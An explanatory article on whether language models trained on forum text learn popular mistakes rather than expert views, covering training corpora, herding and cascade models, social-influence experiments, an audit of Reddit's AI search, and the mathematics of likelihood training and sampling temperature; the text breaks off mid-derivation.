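# Does training on forum text teach language models majority opinion instead of expert judgment?

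## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text that people have written. Some of that text comes from internet forums, where people upvote and repeat one another's posts. When most people on a forum hold a mistaken view and a few knowledgeable ones hold a better one, a model trained on their posts might learn the mistaken view. The question is whether it does, and whether anyone can still get the better view from the model.

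Suppose someone with a new phone asks a forum whether to run the battery flat before each charge. Most of the replies say yes, repeating advice that suited the nickel-cadmium batteries in older devices. A few people who work with batteries reply that phones use lithium-ion cells, which don't need this treatment and wear out sooner if fully drained. A developer then trains a model on this thread and thousands like it, and a user asks the model the same question.

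### Tokens, models and training

A token is the unit of text that a model works with, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's early model GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe the usual way of making tokens as a middle ground between single characters and whole words. Frequent strings get their own token, and infrequent ones are split into smaller pieces. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

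A language model takes a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text, s₁ to sₙ are its tokens, and the bar means "given". Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so an answer to the same question can be more or less probable depending on what comes before the question.

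Likelihood training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the training text as probable as possible. For each token, the training program takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it adjusts the parameters to raise the average of these logarithms. This average doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so predicting a popular mistake well raises it just as predicting a correction well does.

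A base model is a model that has had likelihood training on a large corpus and no later training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one example. The developers first train on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. They then "midtrain" on a further 100 billion tokens, which combine their best text with exercises in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finish with a stage on long documents. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow the battery question with an answer or with a whole thread in which several posters disagree.

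Post-training is the later stages of training, which turn the base model into an assistant. The Olmo developers train on worked examples of good replies, then on pairs of a better and a worse reply, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and those that earn a high reward are made more probable. People's judgments also shape the model at this stage. The blog post *Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory*, from spring 2023, points out that OpenAI wanted its models to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and that somebody has to make subjective judgments about what counts as truthful.

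A language model produces text by sampling, in which a program draws one token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers can make the draw favor likely tokens more or less strongly by changing the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, it answers yes 70% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the share rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. As T approaches zero, the model almost always gives the mode, which is the most probable answer.

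### How forum text gets into training data

OpenAI's early models relied on forum votes more than on forum posts. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues wanted web pages that people had already vetted, so they collected every page linked in a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score of upvotes minus downvotes. That gave them 45 million links and, after cleaning, a little over 8 million documents. They took the votes as a sign that readers had found a page ["interesting, educational, or just funny"](#), which fairly describes what an upvote measures and does not include accuracy.

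OpenAI later extended the collection to links from 2018, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that the larger version, WebText2, has 20.3 million documents. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), WebText2 supplied 22% of GPT-3's training mix although it held only 19 billion tokens, compared with 410 billion in the filtered web crawl. Training made 2.9 passes over WebText2 and covered less than half of the crawl.

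Other developers used the posts themselves. *OLMo* (2024) lists a separate Reddit portion of 377 million documents and 80 billion tokens in Dolma, a corpus of trillions of tokens. Developers have also used question-and-answer archives in post-training, such as Stack Exchange, a network of sites on particular subjects. For *LIMA* (2023), researchers built worked examples from the top answer to each Stack Exchange question they chose, if that answer scored at least 10, and hand-picked others from the most upvoted posts in two Reddit communities.

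More recent open corpora often have no separate forum portion. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that 76% of the pretraining corpus made for Olmo 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and a little Wikipedia. The 76% includes forum threads. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to sort pages by format and ran it over 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text to find out how much of such a crawl is forum threads. They also measured what remained after two popular quality filters, programs that score pages and keep the highest-scoring ones.

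| Share of tokens | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Both together | 9.1% | 5.6% | 15.0% |

So the forum share nearly triples from one filter to the other. If the web part of the Olmo 3 corpus resembled the cleaned crawl, forums would supply about 7% of the whole corpus, or from 4% to 11% depending on which of the two filters was used. These are rough estimates, since the Olmo developers used their own filters.

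The DCLM filter favours forums because it learned partly from answers that Reddit users had voted up. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that the developers trained the filter on 200,000 examples of good text and as many ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples came from a set of instructions and replies. The other half paired questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations, with their highest-scoring answers. The filter goes by short sequences of words, so it can recognise the style of a popular explanation but cannot check the content. Pages from the DCLM corpus, which this filter selected, account for 3.71 trillion of the roughly 3.9 trillion pretraining tokens in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Forum material can also enter training as synthetic text. Questions and answers generated from Reddit posts make up 5.9% of the midtraining mix in *Olmo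 3*.

Much less is public about the commercial models. Fortune (2023) reported that Google and OpenAI had both acknowledged training on Reddit data by the time Reddit announced charges for access. In February 2024, Google agreed to pay $60 million a year for a licence, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). That May, OpenAI (2024) announced a deal for access to Reddit's live data feed, and Quartz (2026) confirms that the deal covers training. Reddit was still discussing further licences in the summer of 2026 but had announced none, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit has since planned to test a mode that only logged-in users can read, partly to stop AI companies from scraping its pages. None of these announcements gives the share of forum text in a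 commercial model's training data.

### Three claims that people run together

Somebody who complains that a chatbot "just repeats what Reddit thinks" could mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The complaint may be that the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers to a question match how common those answers are in its training text. If seven in ten posters answer yes to the battery question, the model would give "yes" a probability of about 0.7. Checking this requires access to the model's probabilities and a count of the answers in the training text.

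Or it may mean that the user gets the most common view as an answer. A model can match the forum's split of opinion without always giving that answer. At a temperature of 1, a model that matched the seven-to-three split would give the minority's answer in three conversations out of ten, and at a temperature near zero it would never give it. Post-training can then make the majority's answer more or less likely. For example, trainers who reward the correct reply about batteries can make it the model's usual answer, regardless of how the forum voted.

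The most serious version is that the model lacks the minority's knowledge altogether. This does not follow from the other two. A model can give the popular answer to a bare question and still have learned what battery engineers write, because its probabilities depend on the preceding text. If the same question follows three posts about electrode chemistry, "no" may become the likelier continuation. A reader's comment under the 2023 blog post gives an example. The reader asked ChatGPT what *Éléments de mathématique*, a famous French treatise, had to offer mathematics education, and got effusive praise. Asked the same about Bourbaki, the pseudonym under which the treatise was written, ChatGPT gave a mostly neutral account that mentioned critics. The reader guessed that admirers tend to use the title and detractors the name. The comment reports only one exchange per wording, and the guess is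 untested, but the example shows how a single word can change which opinions a model gives.

Some evidence also suggests that forums hold knowledge worth learning. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of web text to estimate which mixture would best predict correct answers on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects. The estimated best mixture tripled the share of question-and-answer forums, from 0.8% to 2.4%, and barely changed the shares of comment sections and discussion forums. Results from such small models are weak evidence about today's largest ones, and a page can be useful without being written by an expert. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that forum text teaches only popular errors.

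A model could still lack the minority's knowledge if the experts posted too rarely or a filter dropped their pages. A wrong answer to a plain question is not enough to show this, so the knowledge has to be tested directly.

### A worked example

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a corpus holds 1,000 posts on one question with two possible answers. Experts wrote 20% of the posts, and 90% of those are right. Laypeople wrote the other 80%, and 25% of those are right.

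| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by experts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Posts by laypeople | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| All posts | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

In all, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38, so 38% of posts are right and the majority view is wrong. Laypeople wrote slightly more of the right posts than experts did, because there are so many laypeople. Experts wrote 47% of the right posts but only 20 of the 620 wrong ones, about 3%, so the answer in a post is a clue to who wrote it.

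The majority is wrong in this example because all 620 wrong posts give the same answer, as they do when people share a misconception. With only two possible answers, they have to. If there were four possible answers and the wrong posts were spread evenly over three of them, each wrong answer would have about 207 posts, and the right answer, with 380, would be the most common. The example also leaves out herding, the habit of adjusting what one says to what others have already said.

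Experts are wrong in 10% of their posts in this example, and a model that reproduced expert posts in proportion would be wrong just as often. A whole profession can also be mistaken. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes many of them. The majority view, expert judgment and the truth can therefore differ, and a method that finds one can miss the others.

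Statisticians worked on a version of this problem long before chatbots. The 2023 blog post describes a model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for cases where several doctors read the same medical records. The model assumes there is one true value, such as whether a patient smokes, treats each doctor's reading as a noisy measurement of it, and estimates each doctor's accuracy and bias. In 1986 A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in an anthropology journal. According to the post, the theory allows for more than one consensus among respondents. Applied to the battery thread, it could identify a lay consensus and an engineers' consensus, but deciding which is right about lithium-ion cells would take evidence about batteries.

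## Why the majority in a forum can be wrong

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a group can trust a majority vote. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of which is right. It assumes that every member has the same probability, p, of choosing the right answer, and that the members choose independently, so that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of members n, the chance that the majority is right is

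P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With 101 members who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, that falls to about 2%. Adding members pushes the first figure toward 100% and the second toward zero.

In the worked example, only 38% of the 1,000 posts were right. A majority of 101 posts drawn at random from such a corpus would be right less than 1% of the time, and a majority of a larger sample would be right even less often. So a forum's majority can be wrong because its members do worse than chance on a given question. People who guess between two answers are right half the time, so ignorance alone doesn't explain this. Something has to push many of them toward the same wrong answer, as the outdated battery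 advice does. Such a shared mistake is a coherent error, which doesn't cancel out as scattered mistakes would.

Researchers have found such errors in real groups. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study of people who rated engineering designs, which found a cluster of consistently wrong raters alongside the cluster of experts. It also describes work by the psychologist Asher Koriat, who found that discussion made groups more accurate when their members were already better than chance and less accurate when they were worse. We would expect this if discussion mostly strengthens whichever view a group leans toward.

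### What a thousand posts are worth

The theorem's other assumption, independence, fails on nearly every forum. Posters may have read the same article, learned from the same old advice, or read one another's posts. Their errors are then correlated, and a simple formula gives the amount of evidence lost as a result.

Let r be the average correlation between two posters' errors. It is zero if one poster's mistake is no guide to another's, and one if all posters err together. With independent posters, the variance of the share who are right is v/n, where v is the variance for a single poster. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r. The number of independent posters who would give the same variance, the effective number of voices, is therefore

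n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A thousand posts with r = 0.1 give 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten.

| Posts | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Dividing the formula's numerator and denominator by n gives 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n), which explains the bottom row. As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks toward zero but r stays the same, so the value can never exceed 1/r. If r = 0.1, growing a forum from a thousand posters to a million raises the value only from about 9.9 to about 10.

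If eleven independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. The majority of a thousand equally accurate, independent posts would almost never be wrong, but if the posts are so correlated that they carry only as much information as about ten independent ones, their majority would be roughly as reliable as that of the eleven voters. This calculation covers only random variation, though. If posters are on average right less than half the time, a low correlation makes the majority wrong more often.

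### How a thread settles on the wrong answer

Correlation can arise even when everyone reasons well, because people can do best by ignoring their own evidence and copying those before them. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) present economic models of this process. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, who wrote the second paper, call it an informational cascade.

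Suppose people answer the battery question one after another, with yes or no. Before anyone has evidence, the two answers are equally likely to be right. Each person then has some private evidence, such as experience with an old phone, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

The first poster has only their own evidence, so they follow it. The second poster can infer the first poster's evidence from their answer. If the second poster's own evidence agrees, they repeat the answer. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and leave them undecided, and we assume they then follow their own.

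If the first two answers differ, they cancel out, and the third poster is in the same position as the first. If they agree, the third poster has only one piece of evidence to weigh against two, and so repeats the shared answer even when their own evidence points the other way. The fourth poster learns nothing new from that post, so they face the same choice and also repeat the answer, as does everyone after them.

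The first two posters are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree and the process starts again. The chance that the thread eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.155

or about 15.5%. It settles fast, after between three and four posts on average. If undecided posters toss a coin instead, as they do in the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, a wrong cascade forms 24.7% of the time, because the second poster's answer is then weaker evidence.

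If 101 people with equally reliable evidence had answered without seeing one another's answers, their majority would have been wrong about once in 77,000 tries. The thread does much worse because it contains only two useful answers, however long it grows. Posters who join the cascade are acting reasonably, since they are right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if they had relied on their own evidence, but their answers don't pass that evidence on.

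This model fits upvotes better than it fits posts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the field, compares the case in which people see only earlier choices with one in which they also see the evidence behind them. When the evidence is visible, it keeps accumulating and the group ends up with the right answer. A reply that explains why lithium-ion cells wear out when fully drained adds evidence to the thread, at least for readers who can follow it, while an upvote adds only approval. *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs* (Oktar and Lombrozo) similarly distinguishes testimony, which often comes with reasons, from a count of likes, which leaves them out. Such a count is at best indirect evidence, and its value depends on how reliable the people who clicked "like" are.

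Cascades are also easy to break because so little evidence supports them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of Ohio State University lecture notes on the 1992 paper, gives an example in which a hundred people have already joined a cascade. One new piece of public evidence, no better than what any of them had privately, is enough for the next person with contrary evidence of their own to break away. In a forum, the new evidence could be a link to the phone maker's instructions.

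Whether an expert improves a thread's answer depends on when they post and whether people recognise them. The Ohio State notes include a case where the first poster is known to be slightly better informed than everyone else, so all the others copy that poster's answer. If the first poster's evidence is right 71% of the time and everybody else's 70%, the thread ends up wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as when all are equally informed. The group would do better if the better-informed poster waited for a few others to answer.

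An expert with much better evidence can correct a thread's wrong majority. Wolitzky (2022), in the MIT lecture *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*, shows that wrong herds can't last if some people have private evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd. However, everyone else has to understand that a person who contradicts the crowd is probably an expert, or they will treat the answer as a mistake. An anonymous battery engineer who writes "no" under fifty posts that say "yes" has the evidence, but the other readers don't realize that the answer probably comes from an expert. Wolitzky adds that people who answer without looking at earlier answers also help. If every hundredth person does so, and the others know which ones they are, the group can eventually learn the truth from those answers alone.

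### Experiments on social influence

Real people don't calculate like the posters in the model, so it takes experiments to show how much they influence one another. The experiment closest to a forum took place on a news site where users rate each other's comments, much as on Reddit. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave comments an initial upvote or downvote, so that differences in quality could not explain the votes that followed. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

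The false upvotes made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, while other users corrected the false downvotes. If that pattern holds on other sites, users will do something to correct an unfair downvote on an expert's reply, but an error that gets a lucky early upvote will keep its advantage. The effect arose partly because opinions changed and partly because more people voted, on a site where users tended to upvote anyway. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* notes that the effect also varied with the topic. Taylor (2013), in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the outcome as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final score depends on who happened to vote first.

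Path dependence is easiest to see when the same contest runs several times. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this in 2006 with a website where more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download those they liked. Some visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate copies of the site, each showing its own download counts. According to Simoiu and colleagues' summary, stronger social influence made the hits bigger and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other outcome was possible.

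Songs have no right answer, however, so the result doesn't show whether influence moved people away from one. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) used questions of fact instead. The researchers divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student answered six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. After each round, students saw the group's average for two of the questions, every individual estimate for another two, and no one else's estimates for the remaining two. The researchers paid for accuracy, so students had no financial reason to conform.

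To interpret the results, they used an identity that holds for any set of numerical guesses:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

All three quantities are squared distances, and diversity is how far the guesses lie from their average. Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 12. Their average is 9, so the group's error is 1. The individual errors are 16 and 4, which average 10, and the diversity is 9. If the two then see each other's guesses and move to 8.5 and 9.5, the group's error is still 1. Both guesses are now closer to the true value, but the true value now lies outside their range.

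Much the same happened in Zurich when students saw other people's estimates. Their own estimates became much less diverse, but the group's error hardly changed. The true value, which had been in the middle of the estimates, ended up closer to the edge, and the students became more confident. An outsider who took their close agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been wrong. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, a 2015 paper by Madirolas and de Polavieja, makes the same point about biased crowds, whose estimates bunch more tightly around the wrong value once people learn what others think.

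Some researchers doubt that influence does so little good. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes the Zurich result as surprising, because an earlier experiment had found that feedback improved accuracy, whether the feedback was statistics or arguments. Lorenz and colleagues did find that the group's error fell slightly, mostly among students who saw only the average. They attribute this to luck in the choice of questions. The typical guess happened to be too low, and a few enormous guesses pulled the displayed average up, so students who moved toward it tended to get closer to the right answer.

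A much larger experiment suggests that the form in which people see others' answers matters. Simoiu and colleagues collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions about everything from dog breeds to film ratings. They randomly assigned people to see nothing, the three latest answers, three answers from the most confident people, or the current consensus. For the 600 multiple-choice questions, the consensus was the three most popular answers so far, in ranked order. The researchers counted the crowd as right if its most popular final answer was correct.

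| What people saw before answering | Multiple-choice questions the crowd got right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 71% |
| Most popular answers, in order | 67% |

Only the consensus display, which resembles a thread sorted by votes, clearly did harm. With it, the crowd got about 30 fewer of the 600 questions right. The harm arose when the first three people, who never saw anyone else's answers, started badly by chance. Crowds that saw recent or confident answers recovered from these starts, but crowds that saw the consensus did not, even though the display included the number of answers behind it.

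Part of the explanation may be that a ranked list shows everyone the opinions of the same few people. In another experiment that Simoiu and colleagues describe, groups in which everybody had equal influence became more accurate after they communicated. Where a few people held central positions, the group's accuracy depended entirely on how accurate those few were. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of centralisation depends on how the estimates were spread before anyone communicated. Social influence therefore does not always harm a crowd's accuracy, but ranking by popularity is one of its riskier forms.

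### Whether votes track correctness

Herding would matter less for language models if the most popular answers were usually right. Developers have made a similar assumption when using votes to choose training text. For example, they used Reddit links to collect text for GPT-2 and top-scoring explanations to train the DCLM filter.

The experiment by Simoiu and colleagues offers some support for trusting the majority. When people answered without social influence, the most popular answer was right on 72% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Over the 20 questions on a subject, the crowd scored higher than about 87% of its members. Someone who knew nothing about a subject would do well to follow such a crowd.

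But the crowd's advantage depended on the subject. When people estimated the retail prices of products, hardly anyone was consistently better than anyone else, and the crowd beat nearly everyone. When they estimated countries' populations, though, the same people did well on question after question, and the crowd could not beat them. Battery chemistry is surely more like estimating populations. The crowd is therefore least useful on questions where expertise exists, and a popularity count doesn't show which questions those are.

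*The Superficiality Bias* (Barros, de Sousa and de Sousa, 2026), a small Brazilian study, examined what likes measure on health forums. It started from a program that predicts, with nearly 79% accuracy, whether users of a Portuguese-language health site will like an answer. Ten laypeople and six people who worked or studied in nursing, nutrition or psychology then judged answers from the same site without seeing the likes or the program's predictions. The predictions matched their judgments only 57.4% of the time.

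This is weak evidence that likes mislead readers about health. The judges often accepted very short answers that the program classified as not useful, such as a bare "yes" when someone asked whether elderly people can take ivermectin. They called nearly four in five answers useful, although half the sample came from the not useful class, so much of the disagreement may come from their leniency. The health workers agreed only moderately among themselves. Nobody checked the answers against medical evidence, so the study can't show whose opinions about usefulness were correct. It does show that a program can learn to predict likes quite well and still classify answers differently from people who judge them blind.

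### Forums that resist the majority

Some forum users push back when they learn what the majority thinks. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2026), a study by researchers at Uppsala University, analyzes Reddit threads in which people judge everyday dilemmas. It compares judgments from before and after users learned the group's verdict. Rather than conforming, people moved away from the majority's exact position after learning it, and their language became more persuasive.

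This is evidence against the idea that everyone copies the top comment, but it is weaker evidence that a forum can correct its mistakes. People who departed from the majority's particular stance often kept its general orientation, positive or negative. Everyday dilemmas also have no agreed right answer, and someone who enjoys arguing about a stranger's behaviour may still defer to the majority on a factual question about batteries.

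Forum rules can give experts more help. On r/AskHistorians, a Reddit community for questions about history, moderators delete answers that are shallow or can't be supported with sources. The medical community r/AskDocs labels professionals whose credentials its moderators have checked. These rules address the condition Wolitzky identifies, because they let readers tell that an unusual answer comes from someone who knows the subject. Simoiu and colleagues describe an experiment suggesting that experts can help even without a label. Researchers added simulated experts, who always gave the correct answer, to a sequence of people making estimates, and the whole group became more accurate.

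Reputation scores are a weaker safeguard. Sites such as Stack Exchange display the points that users have earned from earlier votes. A high score can reflect years of good answers, but it can also reflect luck in those votes. New users start with almost no points, even if they are experts.

### A search engine that adds to the effect

Since December 2024 Reddit has offered an AI search, Reddit Answers, which finds threads relevant to a question and combines comments from them into one reply. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited it to see whose comments it uses. They turned posts from 20 advice communities into 10,000 short questions, asked each one three times, and collected the threads the system drew on, which contained 14.68 million comments.

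The system chose comments that were already popular. The median chosen comment ranked at the 91st percentile of its thread by score, compared with the 45th for comments it passed over. Score was the strongest predictor of selection. A comment one standard deviation higher in its thread's ranking had nearly three times the odds of being chosen, with features such as length and position in the thread held constant. Chosen comments also appeared earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the original post compared with 5.9 hours for the others, so experts who commented late were often passed over.

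Unpopular comments were seldom chosen. About 5.1% of all comments had a score of zero or less, but only 0.53% of the chosen ones did. Comments that Reddit marks as controversial, because they draw many upvotes and downvotes, were about one-sixth as common among the chosen comments as among the rest. Goyal and colleagues did not check which comments were correct, but when most users get a question wrong, comments from a knowledgeable minority are likely to be unpopular or controversial.

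The preference for popular comments held up in two tests of whether those comments simply answer the question better. The researchers compared only comments that replied directly to the original post, and they estimated how strong a hidden difference in relevance would have to be to explain the result. The commenters' reputation explained little of the preference. Users with more karma wrote more of the chosen comments, but mainly because their comments were already more visible.

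The system was also more likely to choose comments that were formal or told people what to do, and less likely to choose those that drew on personal experience. Rewriting then reduced words such as "I" and "my" from 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the finished replies. A reader who might have discounted "this worked on my old phone" instead sees a general recommendation, which makes it harder to tell an engineer's knowledge from a stranger's anecdote.

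General-purpose assistants, by contrast, rarely cited Reddit when they searched. Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of the questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, with web search available. Only 18 of the 4,932 sources they cited were Reddit pages, and official and medical sites were much more common. GPT-5 searched for only a fifth of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini for fewer than one in twenty-five. They answered the rest from what they had learned in training.

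## What likelihood training learns when posters disagree

An assistant that answers without searching depends on what it learned in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on the 1,000 posts of the worked example, of which 380 give the right answer and 620 share one mistake. Likelihood training scores the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, and the probabilities that score best match the forum's proportions, 38% for the right answer and 62% for the mistake. Training therefore favors keeping some probability on the right answer, even though the mistake is the best single guess about what the next poster will write.

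### Why the loss is lowest at the forum's proportions

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which leaves 1 − p for the wrong one. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average log probability of the text with its sign reversed. For these posts it is

loss = −0.38 ln p − 0.62 ln(1 − p)

| Probability given to the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
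| 0.38 | 0.664 |
| 0.20 | 0.750 |
| 0.10 | 0.940 |
| 0.01 | 1.756 |
| 0 | infinite |

Raising p by a tiny amount d lowers the first term by 0.38d/p and raises the second by 0.62d/(1 − p). At p = 0.2, the first term falls by 1.9d and the second rises by only 0.775d, so a higher p is better. The two effects balance when 0.38/p = 0.62/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.38.

The same holds for any number of answers. If answer i has frequency qᵢ in the data and the model gives it probability pᵢ, the loss exceeds its value at pᵢ = qᵢ by

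Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is never negative. The logarithm of a positive number t is at most t − 1, so Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) is at most Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Reversing the sign shows that the divergence is at least zero, with equality only when pᵢ = qᵢ for every answer. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) expresses the loss as the divergence of the model from the data plus a constant that training can't change.

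Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) derive the equivalent result in *Transcendence* for a model that learns from several sources. The model with the lowest loss reproduces the average of the sources' distributions. In the worked example, that average, weighted by number of posts, is the 38% already calculated. They assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, so the result describes an ideal model rather than any real one.

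Likelihood training uses a logarithmic scoring rule, under which a model that ruled out the minority's answer would have an infinite loss the first time an expert posted. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the logarithmic loss as a measure of coverage because a low loss requires some probability on everything that people write. The intuition that training should favour the most common answer comes from a different rule, which gives a model a point each time its guess matches the next post. Under that rule, the model would do best to guess the majority's mistake every time and match 62% of posts. Guessing each answer in proportion to how often people post it would match only 0.38² + 0.62², or 53%.

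Some evidence suggests that real base models come close to the ideal. In one experiment from *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on two conflicting answers gave them average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. If one answer had won out, the other's probability would have been near zero. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested many base models on trivia and mathematics. They drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group's answer was right. When base models answered directly, the two nearly always matched. For instance, when 70% of a model's samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. This held even for models with under a billion parameters.

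The proposed explanation is that training leaves no easy ways to lower the loss. If a model were 70% confident on questions it answered correctly only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its top answers, so training should already have made that change.

However, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the models' confidence with how often their answers were correct, not with how often each answer appeared in the training text. Their result is also an average over many questions, so a model could give the battery mistake a probability of 0.62 and still be well calibrated if its equally confident answers to other questions were right often enough.

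### Where the majority answer comes from

If the ideal model gives the right answer 38% of the time but a user only ever sees the mistake, some later step must be removing the right answer. The simplest such step is picking the most probable answer every time, which raises the mistake's share from 62% to 100%.

Lowering the temperature has the same effect, but milder. At T = 0.5, the probability of the right answer falls from 38% to 0.38² / (0.38² + 0.62²), or about 27%. But this depends on the 620 wrong posts agreeing. If they were spread evenly over five mistakes, each mistake would have a probability of only 12.4%, and a lower temperature would make the right answer more likely.

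| Temperature | Right answer, one shared mistake | Right answer, five scattered mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 95% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% |

The posters are equally accurate in both columns, and the model has learned the same probability for the right answer in each. Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the sources. Like any vote, it removes errors that differ from source to source but reinforces errors that many sources share.

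Temperature acts on tokens, though, and people can express the same opinion in many ways. Suppose half the posters who are wrong begin with "Yes" and half with "Definitely", while everyone who is right begins with "No". The probabilities for the first token are then 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38, and a program that always picks the most likely token starts with "No", although most posters said yes. This effect seems more likely to hurt expert answers than to help them, because someone who knows batteries may write "Not with lithium-ion" or "It depends on the phone", which divides the minority's share among several openings.

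Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, lists this as one way models lose correct answers they have learned. Under top-p sampling, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set level, such as 0.9, and drops the rest. At that level, a minority answer with a probability of 0.38 would remain, but one with 0.08 would be dropped because the majority answer's 0.92 already exceeds 0.9. The user would then never see the minority answer, however often they asked.

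Post-training can change the probabilities themselves. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model: the base model, a version trained further on worked examples, and a version trained on those examples and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The first two were reasonably well calibrated, but the third was markedly worse. Post-trained models in general tended to be overconfident. Training on worked examples uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, so the derivation still applies, with the examples as the data. Training on preferences or rewards uses a different objective, and a model can do best on it by always giving the same answer.

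### Clues about who is writing

The figure of 38% is the answer to a bare question. Frequency matching holds separately for each context, and some contexts make it more likely that an expert wrote the next words. The probability of an answer is then

p(answer | context) = Σ p(author | context) × p(answer | author, context)

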